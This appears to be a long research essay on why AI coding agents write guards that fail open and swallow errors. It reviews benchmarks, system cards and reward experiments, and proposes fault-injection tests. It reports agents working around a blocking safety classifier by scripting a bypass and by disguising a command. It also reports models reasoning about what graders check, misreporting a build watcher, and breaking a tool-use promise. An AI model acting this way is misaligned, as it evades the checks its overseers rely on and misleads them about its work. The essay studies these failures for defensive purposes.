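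Many studies put faults that hide errors in the same category as faults that block the action. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025) has a defect class called "Checking", which covers faulty validation and error handling. Its examples are an empty `catch` block, which hides an error, and a network request with no time limit, which may leave the program waiting forever. In a guard, that wait would block the action.

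*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026), a later version of that study, compared 787,562 human-written functions with versions that models wrote from the same descriptions. The models' functions were about half as long. The researchers attribute this partly to missing error handling and parameter checks, though they inferred that from the code's size and structure and did not count handlers.

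Broad exception handling was the most common problem in the commits that Liu and colleagues examined, but in another study it was not among the five most common Python warnings for any of the three models tested. The two studies used different models and may have set up Pylint differently, but the type of work probably matters too. An agent that changes a whole program has to deal with files, networks and databases, which a model writing one function from a short description can often ignore. The agent also usually has to get the program to run before it can finish.

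## Whether models choose to refuse by default

Counts from repositories reflect both a model's habits and those of the projects it works on. An experiment can separate the two by giving several models the same specification, with no mention of security, and testing what they write. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) did this with six agents. The agents' code usually worked, but at most a quarter of it both worked and withstood attack. The tests attacked programs whose parts were all running normally, so they measured how often agents leave out protection that nobody asked for, not what an agent's guard does when it breaks.

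### 450 tasks that do not mention security

Wu and colleagues started from 150 vulnerabilities, 115 from public records and 35 that security experts had modelled on flaws in their own companies' software. They turned each one into three tasks of different sizes, in which the agent had to fill in missing functions, rewrite whole files, or rebuild a larger part of the program.

The specifications describe only what the software should do. A language model and five experts compared every clause with the original repair to make sure both the vulnerable and the repaired program would satisfy it. An agent could therefore meet the specification with or without the protection.

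Two hidden sets of tests then graded the code. Each task had an average of 11 functional tests, which checked that the software did its job, and seven security tests, which replayed an attack on the running program. A task counted as a success only if the code passed both sets, because a program that does nothing would pass the security tests.

| Model | Code that worked | Code that worked and was secure |
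|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% |

Several of the researchers work on Alibaba's Qwen models, and Qwen3.8-Max helped write the tests and specifications. It ranks in the middle of the table, which suggests that this gave it no large advantage.

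The type of weakness made more difference than the choice of model. These figures combine all six:

| Weakness | Vulnerabilities | Attempts that worked and were secure | Share of working code that was secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | 24 | 34.3% | 44.2% |
| Access control | 24 | 18.3% | 19.9% |
| Input validation | 16 | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Information exposure | 8 | 0.7% | 0.8% |

One would expect to find guards in the access control and input validation categories, where about four-fifths of the working code was vulnerable. The gap between memory safety and access control is wider in the last column because working code was harder to produce for the memory-safety tasks.

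Wu and colleagues attribute the pattern to where the necessary information is found. A check for memory safety usually concerns the line next to it. In one task, from the image library libheif, the code had to follow a list of references from one image to another. The specification did not say what should happen if the list was empty. Five models wrote code that handled an empty list, but GPT-5.6-Sol's code read the first entry regardless and crashed. An access rule, by contrast, depends on who is supposed to do what, and the surrounding code may not contain that information.

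How easily an agent can tell that it should fail closed depends on where it handles the error. In the `try` block around `may_delete`, the nearby code makes the safe fallback value obvious. But an agent handling an error in a distant function, like a human programmer, may not know that a guard depends on the result.

The 18.3% does not measure fail-open guards. Three of the 24 access-control vulnerabilities are classed as "missing authentication" or "missing authorization", where the original fault was the lack of a guard. In most of the others, a guard gave the wrong verdict. The benchmark's 24 MITRE weakness categories do not include "Not Failing Securely".

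The results also offer little evidence that a model has a fixed policy on such choices. Claude Fable 5 secured 57 of the 150 vulnerabilities in at least one of the three task sizes, but only 18 in all three. Someone who tested it at one task size might have concluded that it could prevent an attack, even though it left out the same protection at another size.

### Allowing what the specification left open

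The experts on the team read 20 failed attempts by each model to find out why they failed. They concluded that GLM-5.3 took a "default-allow shortcut" when a specification was ambiguous or a component was complex. It left out filters on what a component would accept and wrote checks that nothing called.

This is close to the fault Saltzer and Schroeder warned about in 1975, since their principle concerned cases nobody had specified. The audit is weak evidence of how often it occurs, though. The experts read 20 of roughly 350 failures by GLM-5.3 and did not report how many of the 20 fitted the description. They read no successful attempts, where the model may have refused by default. GLM-5.3 came fourth of the six models overall but first on the smallest tasks, with 24.7%, so it did not stand out as unusually insecure despite the habit.

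Those other ways sometimes had the same result. Kimi-K3 treated the specification as a complete list of what to do and left out anything the specification did not mention. GPT-5.6-Sol often reproduced the original vulnerable program from memory, and occasionally replaced a strict check with a lenient one. Some of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's validation did not actually check anything.

In one published example of code that allows by default, the task was to write an importer for YAML settings files in a Java program. YAML is a text format in which a tag can name a type of object to create. The usual Java library for YAML has a default parser that creates whatever object the tag names, so an attacker can upload a file that makes the server run harmful code. The library also has a safe parser that rejects such tags.

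The specification let the agent choose the parser. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol chose the safe one. Kimi-K3, Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3 chose the default, and their code passed all the functional tests but failed all four security tests. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also chose the default, but its code did not compile.

In another case, no model refused. LocalAI, a program for running language models, can fetch a file from an address that a user supplies. If the address begins with `file://`, it refers to the server's own disk. All six models wrote code that worked roughly like this (the original is in Go):

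```python
def fetch_local(url):
    path = url.removeprefix("file://")
    path = os.path.realpath(path)     # follow any links
    return open(path).read()
```

The function will read any file on the server that the program can open, including lists of user accounts and secret settings. The original fix added one check, that the file is inside the folder where LocalAI keeps its models. GPT-5.6-Sol tested its own version before submitting it, but only with files inside that folder, so those tests could not reveal the problem.

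Both cases are evidence that models often accept whatever a specification does not forbid. Neither involves a missing verdict, since the YAML parser worked as documented and `fetch_local` has no guard that could break. The same models may plausibly let an action proceed when a specification doesn't cover a failure, but the benchmark did not test that.

### One sentence about security

The models may have scored low because they did not know how to write the protection, or because they knew how and left it out. To see how much a hint would help, Wu and colleagues repeated all 450 tasks with four of the models and added a sentence asking for code that was "secure and free of any plausible vulnerabilities".

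| Model | Worked and was secure, without the sentence | With the sentence | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% | +21.5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% | +16.9 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% | +15.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% | +1.1 |

For three of the models, a good part of the problem was their default behavior, since they could write the protection but didn't until someone mentioned security. The share of their code that worked changed by no more than 3.2 percentage points, so the extra security had little effect on whether the code worked.

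Even with the one-sentence reminder, more than half of the code from every model was insecure or didn't work. The three models that improved reached about 50% on memory safety and on handling file paths, but their code still nearly always failed to withhold private information or to restrict which addresses a server would contact. Wu and colleagues give no separate figure for access control, which would have been the most useful for judging guards.

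### Broken measurements that become zeros

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, the model that kept reporting that its build watcher was running, describes a test that is closer to the case of a guard whose input is missing. The model receives a small dataset with a few faulty measurements, and is either given code to analyse it or has to write some. Any code it is given handles the faulty values badly, for example by turning them into zeros. The model passes if it notices the problem and corrects it before reporting a result.

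The same mistake can open a guard. Suppose a company is gradually releasing a new version of its website and wants to stop if pages take too long to load:

```python
def average_delay(samples):
    return mean(0 if s is None else s for s in samples)

if average_delay(samples) < 450:
    continue_rollout()
```

Eight of ten samples show a delay of 500 milliseconds, and the other two are missing because a sensor broke. The function counts the missing samples as zero and returns an average of 400, so the rollout continues. Leaving them out would give the correct average of 500 and stop the rollout. If every sensor broke, the average would be zero and the website would appear to have no delay.

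When Claude models failed this test, they had usually noticed that the code was questionable and reported the number it produced anyway. Claude Opus 4.5 was especially prone to this. Claude Opus 4.8 was the first to get a perfect score. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 had also identified the problem every time, as had Claude Mythos 5. The honesty section of the next system card, for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, leaves the test out, perhaps because every recent model passes it.

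The results show that recent models can recognise a dangerous fallback value when they examine a short program for that purpose. They are weaker evidence about the code a model writes in the middle of a long job. Anthropic calls these evaluations "toy" and warns that they don't predict behaviour in long sessions well. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, got a perfect score on them but misreported its build watcher during a very long session.

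### When a guard blocked the agent itself

The later system card describes how an agent responded when a broken guard blocked its work. Some of Anthropic's agents run in an "auto mode", in which an automated classifier can block their commands. During an outage of this classifier, a late pre-release version of Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a script that would run any command added to a text file, so that it could get around future outages. It then saved the method as a skill, a set of instructions for later use. Anthropic does not say whether the script ever ran a command that the classifier would have blocked.

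This comes close to an agent building a fail-open guard on purpose. The agent's commands had apparently been blocked because the classifier could not give a verdict, and the script let them proceed without one.

In another session, a faulty security check was blocking all of Claude Fable 5.1's version-control commands, which record changes to code. The model rewrote a routine command so that the check would not recognise it. The classifier was working this time and blocked the rewritten command.

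Anthropic found attempts to get around a guard in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. No guard had broken in most of the monitored completions, so this figure doesn't show how often agents try to get around a guard that has broken. That rate could be much higher.

### Why attacking a working program misses the fault

Suppose an agent adds the missing check to `fetch_local`, and reads the name of the permitted folder from a settings file:

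```python
def fetch_local(url):
    path = os.path.realpath(url.removeprefix("file://"))
    try:
        folder = load_settings()["models_dir"]
    except OSError:
        folder = "/"
    if not is_inside(path, folder):
        raise Forbidden(path)
    return open(path).read()
```

An attacker who asks for the list of user accounts gets an error, because that file is outside the models folder. The program would pass every security test of this kind. But if the settings file becomes unreadable, the program falls back to `/` as the permitted folder. On Linux, `/` contains all other folders, so the function returns whatever file the attacker asks for.

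The security tests can't detect this, because the settings file is readable whenever they run. A test would have to make the file unreadable, repeat the attack and check whether it returns the list of user accounts.

As of early December 2026, no published benchmark of AI-written code appears to test whether guards refuse by default. Mahmud, Rahman and Shahriyar (2026) came closest with a crash test in *Safe by Accident*. They collected 9,100 solutions from ten models to 24 everyday programming tasks, such as refunding an order. They crashed each working solution just before each step that would change a database, write a file or send an email. Then they ran it again, as an operator would after a failure, and inspected the data.

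They did this with two database settings. By default, Python's SQLite library holds a group of changes until the program confirms them. With autocommit, it saves each change immediately. If a refund program crashes after crediting the customer but before marking the order as refunded, the default setting discards the credit, so the customer receives only one refund when the program runs again. Autocommit keeps the credit, so the second run refunds the customer a second time.

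Of the database solutions that never left data half-updated under the default setting, 54% left data half-updated at least once under autocommit. In those cases the library had provided the safety, but someone testing only the default setting would have credited the model.

These figures measure data consistency, not guards' decisions, and the models answered a single prompt without tools. The method could still be adapted to test guards. A guard's safety can also depend on the program around it. If `may_delete` raises an exception while a web server is handling a request, the server usually abandons the request and the record survives. A batch job that logs the error and continues to the next line of code might delete the record.

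### What a direct test would do

A direct test could start with an instruction such as "delete the record if the policy service permits it", with nothing about what to do if the service is down. After an agent has written the program, the tester runs it with the service in several states, always with a request that the service would refuse if asked:

| Policy service | Record if the guard fails closed | Record if the guard fails open |
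|---|---|---|
| Replies "block" | Kept | Kept |
| Refuses the connection | Kept | Deleted |
| Never replies | Kept | Deleted |
| Sends an empty reply | Kept | Deleted |

A real guard may well behave differently in the last three rows, failing closed on a refused connection and open on an empty reply, so each fault needs its own trial. One trial could look like this:

```python
def action_proceeds(program, fault):
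    database.insert(record)
    policy_service.inject(fault)
    try:
        program.delete(user, record)
    except Exception:
        pass
    return not database.contains(record)
```

The code here swallows the exception deliberately, because a program that stops with an error has protected the record. The last line checks the database instead of relying on the program's reply. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), a paper on rules for agents, distinguishes refusing an action before it happens from letting it happen and withholding the result. A program that deletes the record and then reports "access denied" has done the second, and only a check of the database would reveal the deletion.

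The fault must break the policy service but leave the program running. Mahmud and colleagues used both "soft" crashes, which raise an error the program can catch, and "hard" crashes, which kill the program. The two types gave different results for only five of their solutions. The results could differ much more for a guard, because killing the whole program also prevents the deletion and would make almost any guard look safe.

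The main result is the fail-open rate:

fail-open rate = faults after which the action proceeded / faults that left the guard without a verdict.

The denominator of the fail-open rate leaves out faults that never reached the guard. Say a tester injects 100 faults, but in 40 trials an earlier check refuses the request, so the program never contacts the service. If the action goes ahead in 15 of the other 60, the fail-open rate is 25%. Counting the 40 as successful blocks would lower it to 15%. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* similarly argues that, when no rule evaluated an action, counting it as compliant overstates an agent's reliability and counting it as a violation understates it.

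The tester also has to confirm that the program works, by sending a request that the service permits and checking that the record is deleted. Otherwise a program that never deletes anything would get a perfect score. Models are then harder to compare, because each may get a different set of tasks working. Wu and colleagues therefore also scored the models on the 271 tasks that all six got working, and the secure share still ranged from 17% to 28%.

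The test should include some tasks where failing open is correct, such as controlling a door that must unlock in a fire even if the badge reader is down. A model that always wrote `return False` would get every deletion task right but do badly on tasks like this one. Including both kinds of task could distinguish a model that considers the harm from each type of failure from one that blocks by default.

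Before each round, Mahmud and colleagues checked their own testing program against 58 reference solutions, some of them deliberately unsafe. A fail-open test needs the same precaution, because a low fail-open rate is uninformative if the test can't detect a handler that plainly returns True after an error.

The instructions should also vary, to separate what models do by default from what they can do on request. When Mahmud and colleagues asked models for code that would stay consistent after a crash and be safe to rerun, the share of safe-looking database code that depended on the default setting fell from 54% to 24%. Telling a model only that the code would "run in production" helped much less.

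### How many trials it would take

A small test can easily miss a serious problem. If the true fail-open rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

With 30 trials, this gives 9.5%, so a model that never failed open in those trials might still do so about one time in ten. Dividing 3 by the number of trials is a shortcut that gives nearly the same answer.

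| Trials with no failures | Highest plausible fail-open rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The same arithmetic applies to the perfect scores on Anthropic's test of faulty measurements, but Anthropic does not give the number of trials, so readers can't calculate how high the true failure rate might be.

A few failures also give only a rough estimate of the true failure rate. Three in 30 trials would be consistent with a rate anywhere from about 2% to 27%.

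The formula assumes that the trials are independent, which they often won't be. A model may write nearly the same handler every time it gets the same task. If 30 trials consist of ten solutions to each of three tasks, and the ten are effectively identical, there are only three independent trials, and the highest plausible rate is 63%. Injecting five different faults into one program has the same problem if a single `except Exception` catches all five.

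Mahmud and colleagues allowed for this by treating each task as a unit when they calculated their uncertainty. They found that 39% of 2,049 working solutions left data half-updated, with a 95% interval of 29% to 49%. If the solutions had been independent, the interval would have been about 37% to 41%. Their method resamples the tasks repeatedly, so it would not help if a test found no failures, because every resample would also contain none. The formula above would still work in that case, and using the number of tasks instead of the number of trials would be a cautious choice.

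Comparing failure rates between two groups takes more trials than ruling out a high rate in one group. Suppose agents' guards fail open 10% of the time and human programmers' guards 5%. A test would need roughly 430 independent trials in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Solutions to the same task are so alike that a tester would do better to write several hundred different tasks than to collect hundreds of solutions to a few.

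## Why models write code that carries on after an error

Four causes could explain the swallowed exceptions and fail-open guards in agents' code. Training may have rewarded code that keeps running. Models may also be copying human code, overlooking errors as they write, or guessing at a preference the user never stated. All four could be true at once, but they suggest different remedies. A clearer prompt would supply a missing preference but might not undo a habit from training.

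### Rewards for code that keeps running

Companies train coding models partly by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks, a person or program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score for code often comes from running it. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes rewards based on unit tests, which are short automatic checks of what a piece of code does.

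Any test will catch a crash, but a wrong result that raises no error will pass unless someone wrote a test for it. In *AIRA*, Parris argues that this difference could teach models to hide failures, an idea he calls the "Reward-Shaped Failure Hypothesis". His argument is mainly about human raters, who are likely to score a program that crashes lower than one that returns a poor answer.

*Beware LLMs' pathological guardrailing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, blames automatic signals such as crashes and failed unit tests. Its example is a function that asks a database for a number and returns 0 if the query fails. This version will pass more tests than one that crashes, but if the number is a price, a shop could give its goods away. The AI researcher Karpathy (2025) made the same complaint in a post on X, writing that models are "mortally terrified of exceptions", but said he didn't know what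 the labs do during reinforcement learning. These explanations are plausible guesses by people who have read a lot of AI-written code.

A small example shows what the guess requires. Suppose a model writes `may_delete` many times during training, and the policy service is down in 10% of the runs, perhaps because the training environment has no network connection. An attempt scores 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. The average score depends on the error handling and on what the tests check:

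| If the service is down, the code | Program finishes | Permitted deletion happens | Permitted deletion happens, forbidden one doesn't | Record survives a deliberate outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises an exception | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Catches it and returns False | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Catches it and returns True | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

If the tests used in training check only that the program finishes, code that catches every error scores higher than code that raises one. But a guard that returns True after catching an error scores the same as one that returns False, so this reward would train a model to swallow exceptions but not specifically to fail open.

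Failing open has an advantage only in the second column, where the test checks whether an authorised user can delete a record. During an outage, the code passes that test only if it lets the deletion through. Adding a test that attempts a forbidden deletion removes the advantage. In the last column, the test cuts off the service every time, so failing open scores nothing.

For guards, the reward explanation also assumes that services sometimes break during training and that the tests mostly try permitted actions. Both assumptions are plausible, but labs say little about either. If the service never broke, all three versions would score 1.00 on the first three kinds of test, and none would earn more reward than the others.

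One result from older models doesn't fit well with the idea that catching errors is a dependable way to keep a program running. *Is Vibe Coding the Future?* (2026) examined 450 scripts that three models wrote for construction safety. Only 3.3% of GPT-4o-Mini's scripts had any error handling, compared with 21.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 23.3% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, yet GPT-4o-Mini's scripts ran successfully most often. The three models differ in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence.

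### Experiments that vary the reward

As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have changed a coding reward and then measured how the model handled errors. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) comes closest. It trained small models to judge whether a Python function was correct. A model that answered "correct" received a reward *b* without any check. A model that answered "buggy" had to supply an input on which the function would fail, and received a reward *r* only if it did fail. Calling a buggy function correct was therefore a wrong answer that always received a reward, much like a swallowed exception that no test detects.

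Let *p* be the chance that the model's input exposes the bug. Reporting a bug then earns *pr* on average, and it pays better than keeping quiet when

*pr* / *b* > 1.

For one of the code models, *p* started at 0.735. If both answers carry a reward of 1, that model receives an average reward of 0.735 for reporting a bug and 1 for calling the function correct.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested ratios above and below 1 with two code models, using four versions of a logic task and a set of school mathematics problems. Every run with a ratio above 1 ended with the model giving the honest answer in more than 20% of cases. Runs with a ratio below 1 generally ended at 20% or less, unless the model got better at proving its honest answers before it stopped giving them.

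Rewarding honesty too heavily also caused problems. At a ratio of 3, the two code models recognised only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct, and called most of the rest buggy. Rewarding a model too heavily for stopping on an error might similarly produce guards that often block actions they should allow.

In one version of the logic task, the correct answer could still be read from a model's internal activity after the model had stopped giving it. So a model that has learned to give rewarded wrong answers may still represent the right ones.

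If training rewards only success, even a hopeless attempt is at least as good as stopping. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) added a reward for giving up safely. The model received 1 for success, 0 for an error and an amount *c* in between for a safe way out, such as answering "I don't know". An attempt is then worth making only if its chance of success is greater than *c*. With *c* at 0.8, a model's error rate on problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest, fell from 79.1% to 8.9%. Its success rate was only 3.1 percentage points lower than with a reward for success alone.

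Arora and colleagues needed a new training method to get this result. When they used standard methods on a maze task, the program soon gave up every time if the reward for giving up was 0.3 or more, and almost never gave up if it was 0.1. A lab that wanted models to stop on errors might therefore have to do more than add a small reward for stopping.

These experiments support the general idea that models learn not to stop and admit a problem if doing so earns a low reward. They don't show that the rewards used to train real coding models have this flaw, or that it affects the guard conditions those models write.

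There is also evidence against the reward explanation. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained copies of a small coding model on the same 250 short Python tasks. Some copies earned rewards for passing the tasks' original tests, about three per task, and others for passing about 105 stronger ones. The original tests often rewarded faulty programs. Of 2,821 attempts that passed them but failed the stronger tests, about 48% were definitely wrong.

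The share of attempts that exploited the weak tests stayed flat over 400 training steps, though it should have grown if the reward had been teaching the model to exploit them. On new tasks, the two groups of copies finished 0.2 percentage points apart. The model had also produced the same wrong outputs before this training began. Zhang repeated the experiment with two other small models, and the share didn't grow in either.

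This is good evidence that a flawed reward doesn't always spread the behaviour it rewards. But most of the wrong programs were one-off mistakes, each rewarded on a single task. Catching every exception could be rewarded on thousands of tasks, so it might be much easier to learn. The models were also far smaller than those behind current agents, and Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer training.

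### Reasoning about the grader

A model could also work out what its grader checks and write code to pass those checks. Anthropic saw Claude Opus 4.8 reason about graders early in its training, on tasks that didn't mention one. In one task, the model had to add a post to a business's social media schedule, and it listed what "the grader probably checks" while deciding whether to include a signature. In another, a user wanted a lesson to go live on a date that had already passed. The model considered how to satisfy a grader whose clock might be wrong, and didn't ask the user about the date.

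Anthropic took this to mean that, at that stage, the model saw itself as putting the appearance of success ahead of actual success. Anthropic found no clear examples of such open reasoning in the finished model, which also made fewer misleading claims of success than earlier models.

One transcript from a separate evaluation is closer to Parris's hypothesis. A version of the model without safeguards worked on a biology task with two competing requirements. It favoured the one that was easier to check, reasoning that the grader would certainly notice a failure there and probably couldn't verify the other. A programmer who reasoned this way about crashes and silent errors would swallow exceptions. But this is only one of 780 transcripts, and Anthropic was screening them for signs of deliberate underperformance.

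In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether changing a model's beliefs about its grader changes how its code handles errors. They took four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that left out safety training, and trained copies of each on thousands of invented documents, such as blog posts and memos. One copy learned that the automatic grader prefers code that catches errors and returns a fallback value, while users prefer code that stops at once. Another copy learned the opposite. If the first copy writes code that catches more errors than the second's, the model is following the grader's preference over the users'.

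The researchers did the same for two matters of taste, which quotation marks to use and how to build a list. On average across all three choices and 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions of o3 followed the grader's preference more than earlier ones did. The change was much smaller when the conflict didn't involve the grader. The trend was clear on short Python tasks but mixed on a set of more realistic programming exercises.

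These averages combine results for error handling and quotation marks, so they don't show how much error handling changed. The experiment suggests that reinforcement learning made o3 more likely to swallow errors if it came to believe that graders like code that does this. But because the grader's preferences were invented, the experiment doesn't suggest that o3's real graders liked such code.

The effect went beyond style. Højmark and colleagues also had the model promise not to use a certain tool, which it then needed to finish the task. The latest version of the model broke the promise 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewards finished tasks, and 9% of the time after reading that the grader rewards honesty. The earliest version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

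### Copying human code

Models learn from large amounts of public text and code before any reinforcement learning. About a third of the Java error handlers that Kery and colleagues found on GitHub swallowed the exception, so a model could learn to do the same without any reward for it.

Zhang found that the faults were present before the training, which fits this explanation. But the finding doesn't prove that the faults came from human code, because the models had already been trained to follow instructions.

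*AIRA* found that agents swallow exceptions more often than people do, which suggests that copying human code is not the only cause. However, the files it compared may not have been similar enough to support that conclusion. Models might also have learned more from tutorials and quick examples than from carefully maintained software, which would raise the rate even if rewards had no effect.

The construction-safety scripts are also hard to explain by public training code alone. One model included error handling seven times as often as another, though all three presumably learned from much the same code. Differences in model size and later training probably account for much of the gap.

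An agent can also copy the error handling already in a project. OpenAI's prompting guide for GPT-5.3-Codex includes sample instructions that tell the agent to follow a codebase's existing patterns but forbid broad `try` blocks and "success-shaped fallbacks". The agent can't fully follow both instructions in a project where every function swallows its exceptions. If copying has a large effect, agents would probably write worse handlers in projects that already have bad ones. Researchers could test this by comparing new handlers in public pull requests with older ones in the same files.

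### Overlooking errors

Perhaps models simply don't think about what could go wrong. Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, gave models short Python functions and asked what each would return for a given input. They then altered the inputs at random, and in 834 cases the altered input made the function raise an exception. They counted an answer as correct if it identified the right exception:

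| Model | Usual prompt | Prompt that mentions exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 72.0% | 88.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14.8% | 80.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48.6% | 98.2% |

The second prompt added one instruction about exceptions and one example. GPT-5.2 could therefore identify most of the exceptions, but usually didn't until the prompt mentioned that there might be some.

A model could have recognised the error and still supplied a value, because the instruction in the usual prompt was to fill in the function's output and add nothing else. The function also ran normally in both of the prompt's examples. Spiess and colleagues suggest that the models may have followed the prompt too literally.

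The results for different kinds of error suggest that obeying the format is only part of the reason. With the usual prompt, GPT-5.2 identified 83% of the errors caused by looking up a key that doesn't exist, but only 5% of those caused by using the wrong type of data. If the model had noticed every error and merely obeyed the format, the two figures should have been similar.

The reminder may also make models less accurate on code that runs normally. Spiess and colleagues tested models on functions that ran normally, using a prompt that mentioned both exceptions and data types. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 81% to 76%, partly because it predicted exceptions that didn't occur. The other two models did slightly better or about the same.

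An agent that forgets about exceptions may well write a safe guard. The original `may_delete` has no error handling, so an outage stops the deletion. Overlooking errors is dangerous mainly where an error turns into an ordinary value, such as a NaN, an empty list or an exit status lost in a pipeline. It is a poor explanation for `except Exception: return True`, because an agent has to think about exceptions to write that line.

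### Instructions that leave the choice open

An instruction to delete a record if the policy service permits it doesn't specify what should happen if the service is down. In most programs, carrying on after an error is a sensible guess. Someone who asks for a sales dashboard would probably rather see one blank chart than an error page. If a model makes the same guess when writing a permission check, the check will fail open, even if the model would have blocked the action had the user said that safety came first.

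Models change their code when users state a preference. One sentence about security raised the share of working, secure programs by 21.5 percentage points for one model Wu and colleagues tested. *Beware LLMs’ pathological guardrailing* recommends a standing instruction to "fail early and visibly". A commenter on that post says models often miss some of these instructions at first, but can find and replace their own placeholder values when told to review their changes.

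The other explanations predict much the same thing. A reminder helps a model that overlooked an error, and an explicit instruction can override a habit, wherever it came from. The ban on silent defaults in OpenAI's sample instructions still suggests that its model sometimes writes them when not told to avoid them.

*AI coding assistants are getting worse* (hapticpaper, 2026) summarises a test that Jamie Twiss described in a guest article for *IEEE Spectrum* in January 2026. Twiss asked several versions of ChatGPT to fix a program that used a column missing from its data table, a problem that could not be properly fixed by changing the code. The older versions tended to point out the missing column or add a check for it. Twiss complains that newer assistants more often produce code that runs without errors but is subtly wrong. In this case, that could mean using another column instead, which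 would remove the error but produce meaningless numbers.

Overlooking the problem can't explain such an answer, because the missing column was what the user wanted fixed. The reward explanation fits better, particularly if the newer versions had more reinforcement learning. But Twiss's prompt demanded code without commentary, so a model that noticed the missing column could mention it only by disobeying or by building a warning into the code. The newer versions may just have followed the instruction more strictly, as GPT-5.2 may have done when Spiess and colleagues asked it for only an output.

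A reader on Hacker News objected that the article neglected the quality of the prompts and left out the newest Codex models. The article's test was small, and newer models have since replaced the ones it used. Anthropic's test with faulty measurements is also evidence against the article's conclusion, since Claude Opus 4.8 did better on it than all earlier Claude models.

### How to separate the explanations

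The most useful comparison would be between the same model before and after reinforcement learning. Testers would have both versions write the same guards and compare their fail-open rates. They could also vary the prompt and the surrounding code:

| Main cause | After reinforcement learning | If the prompt says the service may be down | If the surrounding code swallows errors |
|---|---|---|---|
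| Reward | More guards fail open | Little change | Little change |
| Copying | Little change | Little change | More guards fail open |
| Overlooking errors | Unclear | Far fewer fail open | Little change |
| No stated preference | Unclear | Little change | Perhaps more fail open |

The prompt in the third column must mention the outage without including instructions for handling it. If the fail-open rate drops only when the prompt also includes an instruction to keep the record, the model probably failed open because it had not been given a preference. In that case, a prompt that prioritizes availability should raise the rate.

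Reinforcement learning also changes how often a model writes error handlers, so the testers should report the number of guards with handlers alongside the fail-open rate.

Few outsiders can get mid-training versions of a leading model, as Højmark and colleagues did through their work with OpenAI, but anyone who can train a small open model could adapt Zhang's design. One group of copies would earn rewards for passing ordinary functional tests, and the other for passing tests that also cut off a service and check that the record survives. If the first group wrote fail-open code on new tasks more often than both the second group and the starting model, the ordinary reward would be a cause. If it did so no more often than the starting model, the behavior must have come from earlier training or from the wording of the task.

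## Why tests and reviewers miss these guards

A guard that fails open reaches users only if someone merges it into the main version of the code. Before that, it usually has to pass tests, and a person or another agent may review it. It can pass both without anyone finding out what it does when its dependency fails.

### A full set of passing tests

An agent might write `may_delete` like this:

```python
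def may_delete(user, record):
    reply = {"decision": "permit"}
    with suppress(ServiceError):
        reply = policy_service.check(user, "delete", record)
    return reply["decision"] == "permit"
```

`suppress` tells Python to discard a `ServiceError` and continue after the indented line. If the policy service is down, `reply` keeps its starting value and the function permits the deletion. The agent then adds two tests:

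```python
def test_permitted_user():
    policy_service.check = lambda *args: {"decision": "permit"}
    assert may_delete(alice, record)

def test_blocked_user():
    policy_service.check = lambda *args: {"decision": "block"}
    assert not may_delete(bob, record)
```

Each test replaces the policy service with a stand-in that always replies. This is normal, because tests should be fast and shouldn't depend on a network. Both tests pass, and they run every line of the function, so its *line coverage* (the share of lines that run during the tests) is 100%. Branch coverage, which measures whether the tests took both sides of each `if`, doesn't help because the function has no `if`. Neither measure shows whether the tests included a failed call to the policy service.

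If the agent had used `try` and `except` instead, a coverage report would show that the `except` branch never ran, but that is unlikely to stop a merge. If a team requires 90% coverage, a 200-line file with only two untested lines of error handling still passes with 99%.

Even a test that runs the error handler can require the wrong behaviour. For example, gptme's old test for a failed permission request asserted that the tool call would go ahead. When an agent writes both a guard and its tests, it can make the same mistake in both about what should happen in an outage, and the tests will pass.

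In Parris's audit of six business systems, the *AIRA* check for tests that cover success but not failure produced 563 findings, about 14% of the total. Human programmers also rarely test for errors.

Agents often write weak tests even when they know which bug to look for. *OmniCode* (Sonwane, Tu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents descriptions of real bugs and asked for tests that would pass on the correct repair and fail on every plausible but wrong repair collected for that bug. The highest success rate in any of three programming languages was 25%, from an agent using DeepSeek-V3.1 on C++ code. Newer models would probably do better, and some of the failures may have come from tests that rejected the correct repair. But these agents had a bug description to work from, which an agent writing a new guard doesn't have.

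### When an agent checks its own guard

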